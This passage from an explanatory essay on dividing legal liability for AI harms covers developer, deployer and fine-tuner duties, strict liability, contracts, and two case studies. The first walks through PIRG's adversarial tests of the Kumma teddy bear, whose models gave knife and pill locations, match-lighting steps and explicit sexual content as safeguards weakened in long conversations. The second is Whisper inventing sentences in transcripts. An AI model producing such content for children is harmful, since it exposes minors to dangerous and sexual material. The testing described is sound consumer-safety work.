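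Garcia alleged that Google had supplied a component of the product. American law generally holds a component's maker liable if the component was itself defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. Under the second ground, a developer that helps a pharmacy design its service takes on a risk that it could avoid by only selling access to a sound model.

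In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, including the component claim against Google. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas the chatbots expressed. Judges assume at this stage that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had supplied a component or that the chatbots had caused the death. Google denied that it had designed or managed the app or any part of it. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others, which left Google's liability undecided.

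Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, notes. Under American bankruptcy law, this has several consequences for people with claims against the company:

- Their lawsuits against the company stop automatically, and they have to file claims in the bankruptcy instead.
- They are normally unsecured creditors, whom the company pays only after its secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy.
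- Anyone who buys the business out of bankruptcy usually takes it free of old claims, so claimants must look to the sale money and any insurance.
- Anyone who had agreed to a settlement but not received the money will probably have to wait in line too.

If $10 million were left to pay $100 million in unsecured claims (both figures are invented), a family with a $1 million claim would receive $100,000. A solvent co-defendant would then matter a great deal to the family, because the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company, does not normally protect other companies. But Florida abolished joint liability for most negligence and product claims in 2006, so a claimant there who proved that Google was partly liable could collect only Google's share from it.

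### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Economists usually treat liability as a way to prevent future harm, so they would place the loss on whoever can prevent such harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the *cheapest cost avoider*.

Suppose each deployer of a model can expect its deployment to cause $10,000 of harm. The developer could prevent 80 percent of the harm across all deployments by retraining the model for $300,000. Alternatively, each deployer could prevent 90 percent of the harm from its own deployment with a $5,000 filter.

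| | 100 deployers | 20 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm with no fix | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer's fix: harm prevented minus cost | $800,000 − $300,000 = $500,000 | $160,000 − $300,000 = −$140,000 |
| Deployers' fixes: harm prevented minus cost | $900,000 − $500,000 = $400,000 | $180,000 − $100,000 = $80,000 |

The developer pays for its fix once, however many deployers use the model, so its fix is cheaper than the deployers' separate fixes when there are more than 75 deployers. This is a good reason to expect more from the developer of a widely used model.

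Dividing the loss can weaken the developer's incentive to fix the model. With 100 deployers, a developer that pays for all the harm will spend $300,000 on retraining to avoid $800,000 in damages. If it pays for only 35 percent of the harm, retraining avoids only $280,000 of its damages, so it will leave the model as it is. The deployers could pay for the retraining themselves at $3,000 each, which is less than a filter would cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

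Taking every precaution isn't necessarily best either. After the developer's fix, an average deployer has only $2,000 of expected harm left, so a $5,000 filter would cost more than it saved. But a pharmacy whose expected harm was $100,000 before the fix would still face $20,000, and the filter would be well worth buying.

The calculation also assumes that the developer's fix reaches every deployer. If the deployers had downloaded the weights and only 40 of the 100 installed the new version, the developer would spend $300,000 to prevent $320,000 of harm, and the filters would be a much better investment. Courts rarely have such figures, and companies have a reason to exaggerate the cost of their own precautions. The method is most useful when the difference between the options is so large that bad estimates wouldn't change which one is better.

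### The case for strict liability, and its costs

Support for making developers strictly liable grew in 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents. Kahn compares strict liability to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay for any injuries it causes, whatever precautions the owner took. The law professor Paul Ohm urged the Senate to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Strict liability would spare claimants from proving what a careful developer would have done, which is hard in a field with few settled standards. It would also affect whether a company offers a product at all. At 30 wrong doses per 1,000 conversations, the pharmacy service had an expected loss of 60 cents per conversation. If the company earned 50 cents per conversation and had to pay for every injury, it would improve the service or close it. At one wrong dose per 10,000 conversations, the expected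 loss is a fifth of a cent per conversation, and the service can continue.

Liability could be costly for developers of open models. A developer that earns one cent per conversation could raise its price by a fifth of a cent to cover that loss. One that gives its weights away has no price to raise and cannot count or correct the copies. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. The EU's exemption for non-commercial software deals with much of this problem by leaving liability with the commercial company that builds on a free model. A company that releases weights as part of its business gets less protection, which seems reasonable if it expects to profit.

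Strict liability could also reduce competition. A developer that has to pay for mistakes in other companies' products will want more control over them, and Kahn thinks AI companies might move into their customers' markets. The developer might run its own pharmacy service, or supply only large chains with good insurance. Making deployers strictly liable instead would also cause problems. Blycha and colleagues argue that a risk companies can't manage or insure will discourage them from using AI agents.

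Strict liability may not do enough to deter the largest disasters. A company with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether it causes $100 million of damage or $5 billion. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it.

There is a good case for holding a commercial developer strictly liable for ordinary injuries when it hosts a defective model, since it can include the risk in its prices and correct the model. The case is much weaker when a developer releases a model for free. Neither arrangement should relieve the pharmacy chain of liability, because it is usually in the best position to know that customers will act on the answers.

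### What contracts can and cannot shift

Companies can shift much of this liability among themselves by contract. In an *indemnity*, one company promises to cover another's liability. For example, the fine-tuner might promise to repay the chain for any damages caused by errors in the model. A contract can also cap what one company owes another, or require a company to carry insurance.

These terms don't bind the injured person, because under the EU directive no contract can limit or exclude a company's liability to her. A notice that the chain accepts no responsibility for its answers would therefore not defeat her claim. Companies have more freedom to limit their liability for losses the directive doesn't cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from an AI agent, and the directive would not prevent this because it doesn't cover purely financial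 losses.

Liability caps in contracts between companies can greatly change what each one pays. Suppose the chain has paid the customer $1,000,000 and the developer's fair share is $400,000, but the developer's standard terms cap its liability to business customers at $50,000. If the cap is valid under national law, the chain recovers only $50,000 and loses the other $350,000, perhaps because it was too small to negotiate the terms. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the Act would make terms between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability under the Act or related state law.

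The EU directive protects small software companies by letting a manufacturer that builds their software into its product waive in advance its right to recover damages from them. If the chain had signed such a waiver for the fine-tuner, the customer would still be compensated in full, but the chain would have to absorb the fine-tuner's $350,000 share even if the fine-tuner were solvent.

An indemnity is also only as good as the ability of the company that gives it to pay. If the fine-tuner had promised to repay the chain in full and then become insolvent, the chain would be an unsecured creditor. The chain should therefore ask for proof of insurance along with the promise, and check that the policy does not exclude harm from AI.

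## Two real cases worked through: a talking toy and a medical transcription tool

The pharmacy example was invented, so it could include every contract, error rate and profit margin. Real cases are missing some of these facts, so an investigator has to leave some answers blank. In the first case below, a toymaker put other companies' language models into a teddy bear, apparently without fine-tuning them. In the second, a company fine-tuned a speech recogniser and supplied it to clinics. The evidence in both cases concerns what the systems produced and does not document any injury.

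### PIRG's tests of the Kumma bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, a company in Singapore. When a child holds down a button in the bear's paw and talks, the toy sends the child's words over the internet to a language model and plays the answer through a speaker. In 2025 the default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but owners could choose others on a website, including one from the French developer Mistral.

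The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) explains that adult researchers tested the toys without children. They asked the toys where to find dangerous objects and whether they would discuss subjects such as sex and drugs. They asked these kinds of questions at the start of a conversation and again in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. One toy could not stay online long enough to test. Answers varied between attempts, so the findings are examples rather than error rates.

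| What the bear did | Model in use |
|---|---|
| Said where people usually keep knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | GPT-4o |
| Gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match | Mistral Large |
| Explained sexual practices in explicit detail in long conversations | GPT-4o |

In the long conversations, the researchers raised a sexual subject first, and the model then brought up others they had not mentioned. Murray and colleagues thought a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way.

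Other people soon confused these details. A California State Senate (2026) letter to OpenAI and the toy company Mattel described a bear that used an OpenAI model, discussed graphic sexual topics "with a minor" and explained how to light a match. But the person talking to the bear was an adult, and the match instructions came from Mistral's model. Anyone who relied on the letter would hold OpenAI responsible for another developer's output and believe that a child had heard all this, when the tests show only that a child could have.

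### The suspension and the relaunch

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies the day after PIRG published its findings in November 2025. Landymore reports in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids* that FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, spent a week reviewing them and put them back on sale. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes tighter topic rules that the company enforces through its own servers and that customers can't switch off.

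When PIRG retested the bear in December, the toy no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. This is good evidence of improvement, because PIRG had found the original problem and had no reason to favor the company, but a short test can't show how rare the failures have become.

It is hard to establish which model the relaunched bear used. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* confirmed that FoloToy was selling it again, and according to press reports it now ran on a service from the Chinese company ByteDance. But FoloToy's website also offered OpenAI models, which Landymore took as a sign that the suspension had ended. Months later, OpenAI told PIRG that it had not restored access. FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not have, opened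 another account, or downloaded one of the models whose weights OpenAI publishes. FoloToy has said only that its toys do not depend on a single provider. An investigator would need its bills and server logs even to list the parties involved.

### Whether the usage policy moved the duty

PIRG asked OpenAI why toy companies could use its models. OpenAI cited its usage policies, which require businesses to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it let toymakers build products for them on the same technology.

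The policy was a term of FoloToy's contract with OpenAI, so it gave FoloToy a duty to OpenAI, which OpenAI enforced by cutting off access. But FoloToy already owed children much the same duty, because a company that sells talking teddy bears should find out what they talk about. FoloToy would have been just as careless if OpenAI had never written a policy.

The policy's effect on OpenAI's own duty is less clear. FoloToy chose the product and its audience, and only FoloToy could test the finished bear. OpenAI has far too many business customers to test each one's product. So it was sensible to make the toymaker responsible for the first check.

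But OpenAI kept a supervisory role. In FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, the company said of its rules that "we monitor and enforce them". It could see signs of misuse in its server traffic and stop the service within a day. It also knew about the weakness that PIRG's researchers ran into, because in August 2025 it had said publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. FoloToy could have read the same statement. OpenAI offered businesses tools for detecting harmful content, though Murray and colleagues could not tell whether it required toymakers to use them.

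PIRG later tested how closely developers supervise such customers. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG's researchers signed up for access to models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Only Anthropic asked how they would use its models and whether the product was for minors. The other four asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. On three of the platforms, the researchers built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. OpenAI responded that it runs automatic checks and acts against customers who break its rules.

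Adding a question to the sign-up form would take almost no effort and would give OpenAI a list of children's products to watch more closely. Leaving it out is hard to justify by Hand's formula. The question might not have prevented this failure, though, since FoloToy could have answered truthfully and carried on. PIRG also ran its experiment after the scandal, so the sign-up procedure it tested may differ from the one FoloToy went through. A stricter policy is also not enough if nobody enforces it. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys that claimed to run on them.

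The policy is best read as giving FoloToy the task of making the bear suitable for children, and leaving OpenAI with a duty to check that customers like FoloToy were doing so. The dispute is over how much checking that duty requires.

### What the change of model shows about cause

If FoloToy did change the model before PIRG's second test, it is tempting to conclude that GPT-4o had been the cause. But FoloToy also changed its safety rules. There are four combinations of model and rules, and PIRG's results cover only two:

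| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Explicit answers in long conversations | Unknown |
| Replacement model | Unknown | Better behaviour |

The missing results could show that either change alone would have been enough, in which case both the original model and the original rules were but-for causes. Or they could show that only one of the changes helped. Filling the upper right cell would require running GPT-4o behind FoloToy's new rules, and both companies would have to cooperate.

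In the first round of tests, the bear gave unsuitable answers with models from two different developers, so FoloToy's own filters probably did little with either of them. The comparison is imperfect because Murray and colleagues do not report asking both models the same questions. A toy rocket from the company Curio refused most of the questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. It probably used an OpenAI model too, since its privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. If the underlying model was similar, Curio's instructions and filters made the difference, but Murray and colleagues could not find out which model the rocket used.

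These clues implicate FoloToy's layer without clearing OpenAI's. GPT-4o still composed the answers, and a more cautious model might have refused to.

FoloToy's fault is easier to judge than its causal share. PIRG exposed the problem by talking to the bear for an hour or less, which any toymaker could do before selling it. FoloToy later told US senators that it used several safeguards and worked with the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked in a letter why those safeguards had failed and what tests TÜV Rheinland had performed (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). The second question matters because a certificate for the battery and stuffing would not be evidence that anyone had tested what the bear says.

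In the completed table, "unknown" marks an answer that this evidence can't supply.

| Sense of responsibility | OpenAI | Mistral | FoloToy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Supervise customers' use of its hosted model; how closely is disputed | Unknown | Make the bear suitable for children; follow OpenAI's policy |
| Causal | Its model wrote the sexual answers; share unknown | Its model wrote the match instructions; share unknown | It chose the models and the rules; share unknown |
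| Capacity | Knew that long conversations weakened its safeguards; could cut off access | Unknown | Could test the whole toy, change it or withdraw it |
| Fault | Arguable, if it did too little to identify children's products | Unknown | Probable, because a cheap test would have found the problem |
| Outcome | Owes an explanation | Owes an explanation, if guarding against such answers was part of its duty | Owes an explanation and a correction |
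| Liability | No documented injury to compensate | No documented injury to compensate | Lost access to OpenAI's models; no documented injury to compensate |

FoloToy has therefore suffered a sanction although nobody has shown that a child was hurt.

### Invented sentences in Whisper's transcripts

Whisper is a speech recogniser whose weights OpenAI published in September 2022. It turns a recording into text one fragment at a time, much as a language model continues a passage. It is usually very accurate, but when a speaker pauses, it may add a plausible sentence that nobody said.

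In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened. They took interviews with 437 people from a research archive. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group. The team cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds and ran them through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper in April and May 2023. They looked for passages that were longer than the real speech and differed between the two runs, and checked these by hand. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added a sentence about softened butter, and the second added one about egg wash.

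The team found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. The rate was 1.7 percent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent for the control group. Segments with longer silences were more likely to contain invented text. The 187 segments produced 312 faulty transcripts over the two runs. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38 percent of these harmful because they contained violence, false associations (such as a made-up name or illness) or false authority (such as a link to a website). "Harmful" here means that the words could cause harm if somebody relied on them. The speakers were taking part in research interviews, and Koenecke and colleagues do not report that the transcripts hurt anyone.

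The true rate was probably higher, since the method missed any invented text that came out the same both times. But interviews with many long pauses may be harder for Whisper to transcribe than ordinary consultations.

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and found no comparable invented text. The comparison changed the base model but kept the recordings the same, so it is strong evidence that Whisper caused the errors. It is weaker evidence that the other services were free of the problem, because the team had selected those segments for Whisper's failures, and the other services might have failed on different ones.

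By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Luck can't explain a fall that large, because the spring figures imply that a segment failing in one run had about an 80 percent chance of failing in the other (125 failed in both runs and 62 in only one). The team thinks the likely reason for the fall was OpenAI's updates in late November. So the developer could greatly reduce the problem, at least for customers who received the updates.

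### What Nabla changed and what clinicians could check

Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, sells a tool that transcribes medical consultations and drafts the clinician's notes. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians used it and that Nabla had fine-tuned Whisper on medical language. One of the two reporters, Hilke Schellmann, was also an author of *Careless Whisper*, so the article and the paper are not entirely independent.

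In the documentation it published with Whisper, OpenAI had warned that the model might produce text nobody had spoken, and recommended against using it in high-risk settings where inaccuracy could have serious consequences. But Whisper's licence lets anyone use the weights for almost any purpose, so this was advice, not a condition. An argument from Nabla that clinicians, not its tool, made the decisions would seem too narrow, since clinicians make decisions by reading medical notes.

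The warning still matters for deciding who was at fault. Nabla told the Associated Press that it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. Nabla had therefore adapted the model knowing about the defect, which puts it closer to Chai than to the pharmacy's fine-tuner, and it could hardly claim that its supplier had hidden the problem.

*Careless Whisper* doesn't show how well Nabla dealt with the defect, because it tested the original model on OpenAI's servers. Nabla's medical examples might have made invented sentences rarer, or made them sound more medical. Its software also summarised the transcript, which could have dropped an invented sentence or added a new mistake. Multiplying 1.4 percent by the number of consultations would therefore give a baseless estimate of errors in patients' notes.

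Nabla's chief technology officer told the Associated Press that the tool erased the original audio for data safety reasons. This is a serious concern, because recordings of consultations are very private. But without the recording, nobody can run a disputed consultation through different versions of the model, and the clinician can't listen again to a doubtful passage.

Clinicians still had to edit and approve each note, so they could compare it with what they remembered. How much that helps depends on the error. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), a paper on reducing these errors, argues that reviewers can recognise and filter out most text that Whisper invents during speech. Koenecke and colleagues are less confident, noting that a reader can easily correct "orchestra violence" to "orchestra violins", but a complete invented sentence may change what the reader believes about the speaker. Both are probably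 right about different errors. A doctor will delete "Thank you for watching!" from a note, but may not notice an invented symptom after seeing twenty patients.

It would be unfair to make the clinician answer for every missed sentence when Nabla had erased the audio, the best means of finding those sentences. Nabla could have kept the audio encrypted until the clinician signed the note, then erased it. That would have protected most of the patient's privacy and still allowed a proper check.

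An investigator could still study the system in general. Actors could perform scripted consultations with long pauses and background noise, and the investigator could run the recordings through the original Whisper, Nabla's version and the complete product. Comparing each result with the script would show how the fine-tuning and the summary affected the error rate, without using patient data.

### Speech recognisers since the study

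Speech recognisers from makers other than OpenAI now invent text too. In early 2024, Koenecke and colleagues believed this concern was specific to OpenAI. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several makers' recognisers on recordings of noise, for which the correct transcript is blank. Four of them, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25 to 36 percent of the files. A new system designed to detect its own uncertainty did so for 4.5 percent.

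Whisper itself still has the problem. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which its large-v3 version produced text for 40.3 percent of recordings without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) got 86.88 percent for the same version on their own test set, then reduced this to 27.33 percent by adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. These rates depend heavily on which sounds are used, and they come only from recordings without speech. They therefore don't mean that Whisper has become worse since 2023, and they are not estimates of how often it invents text in a clinic.

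Fine-tuners now have better remedies for invented text. *Calm-Whisper* reports that fine-tuning a small part of the model cut invented text on speechless audio by more than 80 percent, with almost no change in accuracy on speech. A company that adapts Whisper today will struggle to claim that it could do nothing. The paper came out in May 2025, so using its result to fault Nabla's work in 2024 would be hindsight.

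The defect may also spread to other models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts, and argues that its faults carry over. *Calm-Whisper*, however, cites a finding that Distil-Whisper is less prone to inventing text in long recordings, so each derived model needs to be tested. A clinic that buys a transcription tool should ask which recogniser it contains, then run it in an empty room and check what it writes.

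| Sense of responsibility | OpenAI | Nabla | Clinics and clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Test Whisper and warn about its defects | Test the adapted tool for medical use; tell clinics what it gets wrong | Check notes before approving them |
| Causal | Original Whisper invented text; effect on Nabla's notes unknown | Unknown whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the rate | Unknown how many errors they caught |
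| Capacity | Could improve later versions; could not alter downloaded copies | Knew of the defect; controlled the adapted model and the recordings | Could compare a note with memory but not with the audio |
| Fault | Unclear: it gave a warning, but its earlier testing is unknown | Arguable, for erasing the audio; quality of its testing unknown | Unknown; depends partly on the time they had |
| Outcome | Would share in an error that came from the base model | Would share in any error in its product | Would share in an error they approved |
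| Liability | No documented injury to compensate | No documented injury to compensate | No documented injury to compensate |

### How adding a fine-tuner changes the answers

FoloToy could examine the whole bear, so it made sense to give it the duty of testing the bear. For the transcription tool, Nabla and the clinics have to divide that duty. Nabla could test the model, but it couldn't watch every consultation. Those took place in the clinics, where staff could watch them but couldn't see what the fine-tuning had changed. A clinic's duty to check notes therefore depends on Nabla telling it what to look for, whereas FoloToy could test the bear without such guidance.

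The causes also take longer to separate, because a third layer raises the number of combinations to test from four to eight. *Careless Whisper* tested base models by themselves, so it gives no results for any of the eight combinations in Nabla's product.

A fine-tuner's involvement can strengthen the developer's defence against a charge of fault. OpenAI's warning about Whisper reached a company that could understand it and act on it, whereas a parent who buys a teddy bear is unlikely to read the usage policy for GPT-4o. The same expertise counts against the fine-tuner, because a company that fine-tunes a model with a known defect ought to measure how much of the defect remains afterwards.

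Some differences between the cases have nothing to do with fine-tuning. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy because it hosted GPT-4o, but it couldn't cut off Nabla, because it had published Whisper's weights. OpenAI also charges for access to its hosted models but not for Whisper's weights, so the argument that those who profit should bear the losses applies to OpenAI more strongly in the toy case.

### Where careful judges could still differ

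Two judges who agreed about everything PIRG found could give OpenAI very different shares of causal responsibility for the bear's answers. One might compare OpenAI's conduct with a world in which it asked new customers about children's products and tested a few of those products. The other might think OpenAI should have kept its models out of toys until it had one that was safe for children, and compare its conduct with that. In that case GPT-4o would never have reached the bear, but the bear might have given similar answers anyway, because FoloToy already offered Mistral's model and apparently found a replacement soon after the suspension.

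They might also disagree about whether FoloToy wronged anyone. A judge thinking about negligence law would say no, since nobody has documented an injury. A judge thinking about morality could say the company was wrong to expose children to a risk it had not bothered to measure, even if no child ever had a harmful conversation with a Kumma.

With Nabla, the main disagreement would be about how to compare the tool's notes with clinicians' own, which also contain mistakes, especially when written at the end of a long day. If Nabla's tool produced fewer errors overall, one judge might see no fault in supplying it. Another might reply that a tired doctor usually leaves things out, while Whisper adds things that never happened, and that patients should not have to accept one kind of error in place of the other without being asked. A trial could check both sets of notes against recordings and count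 each kind of error, but the judges would still have to decide how much worse it is to invent a symptom than to forget one.
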